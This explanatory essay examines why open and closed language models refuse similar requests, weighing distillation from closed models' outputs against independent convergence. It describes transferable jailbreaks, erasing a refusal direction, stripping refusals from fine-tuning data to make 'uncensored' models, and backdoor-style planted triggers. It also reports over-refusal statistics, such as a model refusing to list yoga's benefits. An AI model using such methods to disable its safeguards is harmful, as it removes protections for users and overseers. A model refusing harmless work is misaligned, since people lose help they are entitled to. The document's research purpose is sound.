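# Training on closed models' outputs as an explanation for similar refusals in open and closed language models

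## Open and closed models that refuse alike, and two explanations for it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Llama run on large language models, which are programs that predict the next piece of a text from what came before. All of these chatbots refuse some requests. Although rival companies built them, they refuse many of the same requests, and some have refused in nearly the same words. Some prompts that trick one chatbot into answering also trick another. One explanation is that some models learned to refuse by training on other models' answers. The competing explanation is that models trained separately end up refusing in much the same way without any copying.

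### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it scraped from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but hasn't yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning then trains the base model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples or ratings, turning it into a chat model that follows instructions and holds a conversation. The web contains plenty of objectionable text, and developers also use fine-tuning to keep the model from producing it (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*).

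A refusal is a reply that withholds what the user asked for. Models sometimes state a refusal and then comply anyway, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies only by what they deliver. A model's refusal boundary is the line between the requests it declines and those it answers.

A model is closed if people outside the company can use it only through the owner's service and cannot inspect its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or other internals. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini are closed. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, as with Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The makers of open models often still keep the training data private, which makes it harder to find out what a model learned from.

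A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, and the attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers under the attack. A jailbreak transfers when someone finds it on one model, the source, and it also works on another, the target. Zou and colleagues found a jailbreak on small open models and showed that it could also work on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude.

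Distillation means training one model, the student, on text that another model, the teacher, produced. Developers do this because it is a cheap way to pass on skills, and they usually check whether the student learned them. According to *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026), these checks do not cover whether the student also picked up the teacher's safety behaviour. An open model's exposure to a closed model is the amount and kind of text from the closed model in the open model's training data, at any stage of training.

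### The same requests

Two models can refuse the same requests, word their refusals similarly, or produce refusals through similar internal mechanisms. They can easily share one of these similarities without the others, though people tend to conflate the three.

Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model. GPT-4o refused 78.5% of them and the open Llama 3.1 70B refused 77%. Similar rates are weak evidence that two models draw the same boundary between what they refuse and what they answer, because two models deciding independently at these rates would still agree on about 65% of the prompts by chance. The rates can also differ widely within a category, as with requests for specialized advice, where GPT-4o refused 20% and Llama 3.1 70B refused 80%. That category has only about ten prompts, so the exact percentages are unreliable,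 but a gap that large is hard to explain if one model copied the other's entire boundary.

Overlap on individual prompts is a better measure. *FalseReject* (2025) reports it on a test set for over-refusal, which is the refusal of requests that a model ought to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, and GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. For the open models Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, the overlaps were above 80%. The paper's explanation is that these two models mostly refuse prompts that other models also treat as problematic. A model that refuses only the most alarming requests will overlap heavily with nearly every other model, whether or not it inherited its refusals from them.

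Older results are ambiguous in the same way. In *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs* (2024), every model had a high refusal rate for requests about illegal activities, but Claude 3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B had higher rates than the others for requests about confidential information. Vicuna is an open model fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, so its similarity to GPT-3.5 is consistent with distillation. Claude 3's similarity to both is harder to explain that way.

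### The same words

Open and closed models sometimes refuse in nearly the same words. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's standard refusal was "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." and Llama 3.1 70B's was "I can't assist with that request." Both models usually gave no reason for refusing.

| Model | Access | Refused in its own words | Blocked by the service | Refusals with no reason | Refusals with an apology |
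|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | closed | 78.5% | 0% | 92% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 77% | 0% | 68% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | open | 91.5% | 0% | 77% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | open | 63% | 0% | 18% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3 | closed | 87.5% | 0% | 9% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 85.5% | 3% | 4% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | closed | 55% | 9.5% | 5% | 4% |

*Selected models from Li and colleagues. The first two percentages are shares of all 200 prompts; the last two are shares of the refusals in the model's own words.*

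The table also shows that the newer models' refusals are less alike. GPT-4o and the two Llama models are older than the rest, and Li and colleagues suspect that these models' stock sentences reflect cruder safety training. The newer models usually give an ethical reason but differ in what they add. Gemini 2.5 Pro also offered a safer alternative in 67% of its refusals, compared with 39% for GPT-5.3.

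Other work links a model's manner to the company that made it. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) covers 60 models in nine scenes where a user pushes the model, and how a model holds its position correlates with the company. For manners specific to refusing, that pattern appears only after pooling the scenes that call for a refusal. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 refused sensitive requests flatly more often than other models did, while Claude models tended to decline softly and explain why. That analysis looked at cases where models disagreed strongly, so it overstates the differences seen in ordinary use.

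### The same mechanism

What would it mean for two models to refuse by the same mechanism? The usual starting point is the refusal direction. While a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations just after the end of each instruction. They averaged over each set and subtracted:

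$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} \mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at layer $l$ and text position $i$ when the model reads prompt $t$, and $D_{\text{harmful}}$ and $D_{\text{harmless}}$ are the sets of harmful and harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. This gives one candidate for every layer and position, and the researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts.

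In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, erasing this one direction from the activations largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Treating refusal as a single direction is still a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering refusals on safety grounds as well as replies such as "I lack the information". In Gemma 2 9B, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Yet pushing the model along any of them raised the refusal rate in about the same way, and the choice of direction mostly changed how the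 model refused. Two models might therefore share the mechanism that controls whether they refuse but differ in the one that controls what they say. This is one way they could refuse the same requests in different words.

The axes of one model's activation space do not line up with those of another, so researchers cannot compare mechanisms across models directly. They instead use measures of representation similarity, which capture the extent to which prompts that are close together in one model's activations are also close together in the other's.

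### What outsiders can observe

Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which lets people send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which includes weights and activations. Computing a refusal direction requires activations. With GPT-4o or Claude, an outsider can record which requests the model refuses, how it words its refusals, and whether a jailbreak developed on another model works on it. Any claim that a closed model refuses by the same mechanism as an open one is an inference from those observations.

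The observations are hard to interpret because, as Casper and colleagues point out, black-box access does not let anyone study a service's input and output filters separately from the model. The blocked requests in the table show only part of this filtering. Google's service stopped 9.5% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro before the user saw any reply, while the open models had no such blocks. A filter can also make a model seem more cautious than it is. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* attributes Claude 4 Opus's high refusal rate on biological questions to classifiers that Anthropic added as a safeguard. If a jailbreak fails against a filtered service, the model may have refused, or the filter may have blocked it.

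A closed model's owner can study its internals. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations within Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. A follow-up in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread describes one refusal, in which features for weapons activated features for harmful requests and refusals, and these promoted the first word of the reply. That at least resembles what people find in open models. But Lindsey and colleagues worked through a simplified replacement for the real model and got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so even the owner can see only part of how the model works.

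### Two causal chains

In the distillation explanation, a company trains its closed model to refuse, and that model's answers, including its refusals, accumulate in datasets and on web pages. Another developer then trains an open model on some of this text, deliberately in fine-tuning or perhaps unknowingly in pretraining. The open model learns the wording of the refusals and part of the boundary between what the closed model refuses and what it answers. If it also learns the closed model's way of distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, prompts that get past one model's refusals will tend to get past the other's. If this explanation is right, the more of a closed model's output an open model was trained on, the more similar their refusals should be, and a model trained on ChatGPT's outputs should refuse more like ChatGPT than like Claude. Zou and colleagues similarly suggested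 that Vicuna's ChatGPT training data might explain why their attack worked better on GPT models.

The convergence explanation is that separately trained models would develop similar refusal mechanisms, with similar boundaries and weak points, without copying each other. People write differently about harmful and harmless things, so any model that predicts human text well benefits from representing the difference. Each company's safety training then rewards refusing harmful requests, and the easiest way to satisfy that training is to connect refusal to a distinction the model already represents. If this is right, open and closed models should resemble each other even when the open ones had no exposure to closed models' outputs. Supporters look for evidence such as *Universal Refusal Circuits Across LLMs* (2026), whose method transfers the weakening of refusal from one model family to another.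 Convergence explains similar wording much less well. Nothing about harm forces two models to settle on "I can't assist with that request", although it would not be a very unlikely coincidence for such a short, bland sentence.

### Common causes that belong to neither

Some resemblance needs neither explanation, most obviously where companies have similar policies. No company wants its product to help with violent crime, and the models in the test by Li and colleagues refused about 95% of requests about it, against 47% of requests for specialized advice. Agreement on violent crime is therefore poor evidence for anything except similar rules. Policies on style may also change together. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4% at both companies.

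Public safety datasets are another shared cause of similar refusals. *FalseReject* drew on eight existing collections, including HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and XSTest, to build its prompts. Developers who train or tune against the same public collections will push their models towards the same decisions on the same kinds of request, even if none of them uses a rival's outputs.

Models also train on ordinary human writing, in which people often decline requests. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refuse some harmful requests before any safety fine-tuning. Web text is hard to classify because some of it now comes from chatbots, and a comment on the post gives ChatGPT text in the pretraining data as one reason why newer base models refuse more eloquently. Refusals written by chatbots belong to the distillation explanation, but those written by people are a source that open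 and closed models share. Explaining similar refusals by this shared source overlaps with the convergence explanation, whose stronger form holds that models would organize the concept of harm in a similar way even if they had trained on different texts.

### How both explanations can be true

Distillation may make two models alike internally. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the output of its reasoning model R1. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that refusal patterns from the Llama student carried over to the Qwen student. The two students began as base models from different companies, so someone who did not know they shared a teacher could easily take this for convergence. A high representation similarity between them would be a real similarity of mechanism, but copying could still have caused it.

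The two causes can also work together. A base model that already separates harmful from harmless requests has less to learn from a teacher's refusals, and may need only a few examples to apply them to the right requests. In that case the model gets the distinction from convergence, and the wording and exact boundary from distillation. How much each cause contributes to the resemblance may well differ between wording, boundary and mechanism.

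### Why the cause matters

Researchers studying the internal mechanisms of refusal mostly use open models, whose internals they can inspect. All 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied were open. If separately trained models converge on one mechanism, findings from such studies should hold fairly well for closed models too. If the similarity comes from training on closed models' outputs, a finding on an open model trained this way may hold for its teacher and the teacher's other students but fail for a closed model with a different training history. Similarly, if an attack is developed on one model and tested on another with the same teacher, its success rate could overstate the danger to models without that teacher.

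*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that whether the distilled Llama model refused depended on the opening sentence of its written reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the refusal developed gradually over the whole trace. The paper suggests that distillation may be part of the reason, since a student model learns to imitate reasoning it never had to discover itself. It warns that safety research on distilled open models may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

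## How fine-tuning on a chatbot's answers copies its refusals

The most direct way for an open model to pick up a closed model's refusals is fine-tuning on the closed model's answers. A developer sends a large batch of prompts to the closed model and saves each prompt and answer as training data. Some of the answers are refusals, and unless the developer removes them, the open model learns to write them the same way it learns to write code or summarize an article.

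### How training makes a refusal more probable

A program first splits the teacher's answer into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The student predicts each token from the prompt and the tokens before it, and training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's tokens more probable. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

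Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the teacher's answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student, with weights $\theta$, assigns to that token. Suppose the teacher's answer starts with "Sorry" and the student assigns that word a probability of 5%. The word adds $-\ln 0.05$, or about 3.0, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 90%, the word adds only about 0.1.

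Making one token more probable makes its competitors less so. The student computes a raw score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss at position $t$ with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - \mathbb{1}[v = y_t]$$

The last term is 1 for the token that the teacher wrote and 0 for every other token. Training moves the scores against the slope, so the score for "Sorry" rises and all the others fall, including those for words such as "Sure" that would open a helpful answer. The first word matters a great deal because, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* points out, a chat model that doesn't reason before replying has to decide whether to refuse before it writes anything, and safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of its replies.

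Nothing in this loss marks refusals as special, so their effect depends on how common they are and which prompts they answer. Imagine a group of prompts that the student can't tell apart, of which the teacher refused a share $q$. If the student refuses each of them with probability $p$, its average loss from that choice is

$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p = q$. A student whose teacher refused 30 of 100 such prompts would end up refusing any one of them about 30% of the time. It would have its teacher's refusal rate without having its teacher's boundary. To copy the boundary, the student has to represent whatever distinguishes those 30 prompts from the other 70, and a small model may not.

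### Alpaca, Vicuna and the "uncensored" models

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, which they made by fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama base model on about 52,000 instructions and answers. The answers came from text-davinci-003, a closed OpenAI model of the same generation as ChatGPT. Vicuna followed within weeks, fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had posted on the website ShareGPT. Both models started as base models with no safety training, so any refusals they had came from OpenAI's answers or from pretraining.

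The size of these datasets is a poor guide to how much refusing they taught. A language model wrote most of Alpaca's instructions, largely for everyday tasks that text-davinci-003 had little reason to refuse. Vicuna's prompts came from real users, who asked ChatGPT for many things that it declined. Any count of the refusals also depends on whether it includes partial ones, such as answers that open with "As an AI language model" and then help anyway.

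Later in 2023, hobbyists such as the developer Eric Hartford removed refusals and moralizing replies from datasets of this kind, mostly by searching for stock phrases, and trained "uncensored" models on what remained. These models answered many requests that the originals declined. This is consistent with the originals having learned to refuse from ChatGPT's answers, but the filtered datasets consisted of tens of thousands of examples of complying, and training on those can weaken refusals wherever a model learned them. The uncensored models therefore show that fine-tuning data can control whether a model refuses, but not that the original models' refusals came from that data.

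### Copying the phrases

Stock phrases should be the easiest part of a chatbot's answers to copy, because the same few tokens follow thousands of different prompts. The fine-tuned model can learn a phrase without learning much about when to use it.

The wording of copied refusals may be more or less uniform depending on when the developer collected the data. According to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, earlier ChatGPT models learned either to comply fully or to refuse with a line like "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". With GPT-5, the company began training for partial answers that leave out the dangerous details and offer safe help. In its example, a user asks for the electrical details of igniting fireworks. The older o3 model calculates the numbers, while GPT-5 declines to give them and refers the user to safety standards and licensed professionals. A model trained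 on GPT-5's answers therefore has no single refusal sentence to copy. If an open model still refuses in the old wording, that is weak evidence that its training data included older chatbot text, though its developer could also have written the line.

### Copying the boundary

The boundary between what the teacher refuses and what it answers is harder to copy, since the student is trained only on the teacher's responses to the prompts that the developer happened to send. Those responses can also depend on details unrelated to harm, such as the template around each request. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026), a Gemma 3 teacher refused 32% of harmless requests and its student refused 10%, so matching the teacher would have made the student refuse more of them. When the researchers changed the template, the teacher's rate fell to 12% and the student's rose to 19.5%. A developer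 who distilled this teacher under the first template would pass on a much more cautious boundary than one who used the second.

Text also carries less information than the probabilities used to generate it. A developer who has the teacher's weights can train the student to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token. These probabilities can show, for instance, that the teacher nearly refused a request it answered. Outsiders often can't get them from closed models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) suggests that this missing information matters for narrow rules. The researchers planted a hidden rule in teacher models that made them refuse almost every time a particular trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained on the probabilities could inherit substantially more. Transfer also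 depended on whether the trigger appeared in the training data. A planted trigger is more artificial than a real policy on, say, medical advice, but a real rule should also be hard to learn from text if few of the developer's prompts touch on it.

### Copying the reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and a student model can copy that too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* tested how far the chain determines a refusal. For each of 1,946 prompts, the researchers had four open models write five chains of thought and then five replies to each chain, and scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. The scores varied much less once the chain was fixed, so the decision was still open when the reasoning began.

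They then chose 32 prompts per model on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain, and had the model rewrite the rest of the chain starting from later and later sentences. They used this method to trace the refusals of R1's Llama student to the chain's opening sentences.

For one of these prompts, about identity theft, the researchers started the Llama student's reasoning with several opening sentences and sampled 15 continuations of each. Two openings that meant nearly the same thing led to average scores of 0.00 and 0.98. R1's Qwen student scored 0.13 and 1.00 with the same two openings. The two students' scores differed more with other openings. A third opening, for example, led to scores of 0.18 for the Llama student and 0.58 for the Qwen student.

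The researchers suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1, but they did not test R1, and they tried only openings taken from the Llama student. They also did not try the openings on a student of a different teacher, and I would want to see that test before accepting the explanation. A model that continues text coherently will tend to follow an opening that leans towards helping, so models with no common teacher might show the same pattern.

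R1 is an open model whose reasoning anyone can read. The owners of closed models usually hide the models' reasoning, so a student of a closed model is trained on only the final answer and perhaps a short justification. It can learn that the teacher refused a request without learning the reasoning that led to the refusal.

### What happened to students' refusal rates

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of this route in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's closed o1-mini and fine-tuned three open chat models on its answers, using the loss given above. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. The training was meant to make the students safer, but all three gave more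 unsafe answers than before.

| Student | Before distillation | After training on all of o1-mini's answers | After training on its simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

*Share of harmful test prompts that drew an unsafe answer, from Zhang and colleagues. The teacher, o1-mini, scored 3.1%.*

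The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the other two increases were. Three larger students also got worse, by between 0.9 and 8.4 percentage points, so the problem isn't confined to very small models.

Zhang and colleagues partly blame the kind of answer o1-mini gave. A judge model classed 57.2% of the answers as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" answers, which stay safe while discussing the sensitive subject at some length. When the researchers trained only on the simple refusals, Llama and Qwen became safer than before training, and Gemma's safety fell by less than it had with the full dataset. Removing the other answers also shrank the dataset by more than 40%, so the type of answer may not fully explain the results. Still, models seem to learn short, blunt refusals more easily than careful ones. If so, answers from the newer style of closed model may be less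 effective for training refusal than answers from the old one.

These results count against a simple version of the distillation explanation, in which a shared teacher should make students more alike. Before distillation, the three students' rates of unsafe answers were within 7.5 percentage points of each other. After training on the full set of answers, they were 13.3 points apart. These rates don't measure whether the students came to agree with o1-mini on particular prompts, but training on thousands of its answers to harmful prompts was not enough to give them its refusal rate.

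Students can also lose refusals when the training data has nothing to do with harm. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled small chat models from larger open ones of the same family on a standard set of harmless instructions. Because they had the teachers' weights, they could combine two losses:

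$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{CE} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{KD}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is the loss on the dataset's own reference answers, $\mathcal{L}_{KD}$ measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and $\alpha$ was 0.5, which weights the two equally. On one test, the share of harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B answered rose from 16% to 51% with the usual chat formatting, but only to 19% without the special markers that separate the turns of a chat.

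The teacher probably did not cause most of Gemma's loss of refusals. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same data without a teacher, it answered 53% of the harmful requests. The teacher may have contributed to the change in Llama 3.2 3B, which on a different test went from 12% to 40% with a teacher and to 22.5% without one. The Gemma result supports the second reading of the uncensored models, in which training on many compliant examples gradually removes refusals that a model already had.

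Distillation can increase some kinds of refusal while reducing others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from reasoning teachers refused too many harmless prompts about ethics, but declined only about 8% of questions about events after their training data ended. They were also better than ordinary chat models at withholding private information. A single overall refusal rate would hide these opposing changes.

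### The claim that distilled models lose their safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that models trained to copy another model tend not to keep its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs without permission, and says that models built this way are "unlikely to retain those safeguards". OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) warns that a second model can learn advanced capabilities "without inheriting the safeguards" of the first. If they are right, it is hard to see how distillation could explain why open models refuse like closed ones.

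Part of the conflict comes from what counts as a safeguard. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) describes how the leading American companies use several layers of measures to monitor for, detect and report misuse. OpenAI likewise separates requests that its model would refuse from those that its safeguards would block. Filters, monitoring and account bans are not in the model's weights, so training on its answers cannot reproduce them, and that part of the companies' claim is close to true by definition.

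Refusals do appear in the answers, but whether they reach the student depends on what the developer asked. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to prompt and in what volume. Anthropic reports that the campaigns targeted coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, which means planning and carrying out tasks in many steps. Claude has little reason to refuse a request to fix a bug, so a dataset of such requests will contain few refusals. A collection of ordinary users' conversations, like Vicuna's, will contain many more. The two claims are compatible if they are about different data.

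They also tend to be about different student models. A base model rarely refuses before it trains on general chat data, and it can learn some refusals from the teacher. A chat model that already refuses can come to refuse less after training on coding answers, as Gemma did after training on harmless instructions. The same procedure could therefore add refusals in 2023 and remove them in 2026.

Neither company has shown the loss directly. Anthropic gives no refusal rates for any distilled model. OpenAI describes an experiment with student models, but the experiment was designed to measure how much cyber capability they gained. Both companies also have a commercial interest in making unauthorized copying look dangerous, which is a reason to want independent measurements.

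A dataset with few refusals may not always produce a student that refuses rarely. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) strengthened refusal using only 100 harmful prompts. Their teacher was a copy of the student with its refusal direction amplified, and they trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for just 50 tokens associated with refusing. The share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-7B answered, averaged over seven tests, fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, although Llama 3 8B barely changed. This method was targeted and used the teacher's probabilities, so a hundred stray refusals in a coding dataset would presumably do much less. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* recounts how traits can also pass through data that seems unrelated to them.

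DeepSeek fine-tuned R1's student models on about 800,000 samples of R1's output. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* found no documented safety training for these students, but they still refused some harmful requests. Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba distilled from a larger Qwen model and did not put through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), was more likely to refuse. A company that distils its own model can choose to include refusals and has good reason to.

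Developers who train a model on a rival's outputs can also choose what it should refuse. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write alternatives to politically sensitive queries, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics. In that case, DeepSeek would have chosen which topics to avoid, even though Claude wrote the text. Developers can also add refusals after distillation through their own safety training, so a finished model that refuses like Claude may have lost Claude's refusals and learned similar ones later.

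## How shared web text teaches refusal before fine-tuning

An open model can start refusing before anyone fine-tunes it. Its pretraining text contains many scenes in which one person asks for something and another says no, and a model that learns to predict this text also learns to predict the refusals. People wrote most of these scenes, in fiction, on forums and in customer-service exchanges. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have also posted their conversations with chatbots, including the chatbots' refusals.

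Only learning from the chatbots' refusals counts as distillation, since open and closed models share the refusals that people wrote.

### Why a base model's refusals depend on the prompt

Pretraining uses the same loss as fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, except that it covers every token of every document. A base model therefore learns how different kinds of documents continue, and its reply to a request depends on what kind of document the request seems to come from. Roughly, its probability of refusing is

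$$p(\text{refuse} \mid x) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid x)\; p(\text{refuse} \mid x, d)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $d$ is a kind of document, $p(d \mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of that kind, and the last term is how often a refusal follows in such documents. Suppose refusals follow harmful requests in 80% of chatbot transcripts and in 10% of other documents. If a harmful request has a 20% chance of coming from a chatbot transcript, the model refuses 24% of the time. Labelling the speakers "user" and "assistant" might raise that chance to 60%, in which case the model would refuse 52% of the time.

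The numbers are invented, but they show why a small amount of chatbot text could have a large effect. Its share of the text that resembles the prompt matters more than its share of the whole web.

### How much of the web chatbots have written

Many developers take pretraining text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran AI detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, dated January 2019 to August 2026. They corrected for the detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often each one flagged pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points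 a year after that. Working backwards from those rates, it was about 2% in early 2023 and 11% in early 2025.

Other estimates count different things. He and Govindan (2026) found in *DeGenTWeb* that at least 20.9% of the sites Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 consist mostly of machine-written prose. The share is higher for new material. Researchers at Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford put it at about 35% of English-language websites newly published by mid-2025, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. Pew Research Center also arrived at 35% for pages in a July 2026 crawl with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, though only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a date.

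None of these figures measures exposure to refusals. A published machine-written article is usually the result of a request the model fulfilled. Refusals reach the web when people post whole conversations, complain that a chatbot turned them down, or paste in a refusal without noticing. The estimates also don't separate ChatGPT's text from Claude's or from an open model's. Developers don't train on a random sample of the crawl, either. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages from the least-linked sites but 11.6% of those from the most-linked ones, so a developer who favours well-known sites would take in less of it.

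### The test of three base models

*Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, measured how often base models refuse. The researchers tested Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B alongside a chat version of each (Vicuna for LLaMA 1). They gave every model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and compared the results with those on harmless requests. They always selected the most probable next token, so each model had one fixed reply to each prompt.

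A reply counted as a refusal if it started with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot", "As an AI" or "I'm sorry".

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 48% | 3% |
| Chat models | 90% | 3% |

*Averages over three models of each kind, from Base LLMs refuse too.*

The gap between 48% and 3% is more informative than either number because a base model that apologized at random or out of confusion would refuse harmless requests about as often as harmful ones.

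The 48% figure is less reliable. Phrase matching misses refusals worded differently, which probably matters most for a base model not trained to use stock sentences. It also counts "I cannot" as a refusal when the phrase expresses only a lack of knowledge.

The prompt format also matters. Qwen's base model could respond in the ordinary chat format, but Gemma's mostly repeated the instruction or wrote nonsense until the researchers changed the format, including relabelling the replying speaker from "model" to "assistant". For LLaMA 1, they removed Vicuna's system prompt, a short introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, because it might have influenced the base model's behaviour. They kept the user and assistant labels, which still suggest a chatbot. The researchers warn against giving much weight to the exact rates, since small edits to a prompt can change what a base model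 writes.

### Qwen and Gemma already had the mechanism

The researchers then used 32 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions to compute two refusal directions, one from the base model's activations and one from the chat model's, and tried both on the base model. Adding a direction raised the base models' refusals of harmful requests to over 88%, but could also make them refuse harmless ones. The replies differed slightly depending on which model the direction came from.

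In Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, erasing the refusal direction almost eliminated the base models' refusals, many of which read like a chat model's. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

But both models came out in 2024, so their pretraining text could have included ChatGPT's refusals. The existing mechanism that fine-tuning reinforced may therefore have come from a closed model.

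### What LLaMA 1 did differently

Meta collected all the web text for LLaMA 1 before ChatGPT came out. Other sources, such as books and code, make up less than 10% of the training text and are unlikely to contain refusals in ChatGPT's style. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, which makes it hard to argue that a model needs a chatbot's outputs to learn to refuse.

The base model's refusals were often short and blunt, while Vicuna's were long and moralizing. Adding a refusal direction still produced more refusals, but the direction computed from the base model often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to fulfill it. Erasing the direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. In Vicuna, erasing Vicuna's own direction worked, but erasing the base model's direction did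 not.

The researchers suggest that refusal in the LLaMA 1 base model may not depend on a single direction, and that chat training changed this model more than it changed Qwen or Gemma. One possible reason they give is that LLaMA 1's training data had no ChatGPT text. They also note that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model that sometimes just repeats the instruction, and that pretraining methods have changed since.

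Vicuna's moralizing style and new direction appeared after training on ChatGPT conversations, which fits the distillation explanation well, at least for wording. To show that ChatGPT's answers in particular caused the internal change, someone would have to fine-tune the same base model on refusals written by people and see whether it changed in the same way.

According to a later edit to the post, Qi and colleagues (2024) had already found refusals in the base version of another early model, Llama 2 7B, whose training data ends in September 2022.

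### The argument over what was in the training data

Commenters on the post disagreed about why base models refuse. One doubted that Qwen and Gemma were base models in the usual sense and suspected that their makers had done some safety fine-tuning before release. Another cited the companies' technical reports. Alibaba's report on Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, describes using earlier Qwen models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it, and adding "high-quality multi-task instruction data". This commenter suspected that Alibaba had made Qwen 1.5 in a similar way. Google's report on Gemma 2 describes filtering the pretraining text to reduce unsafe material.

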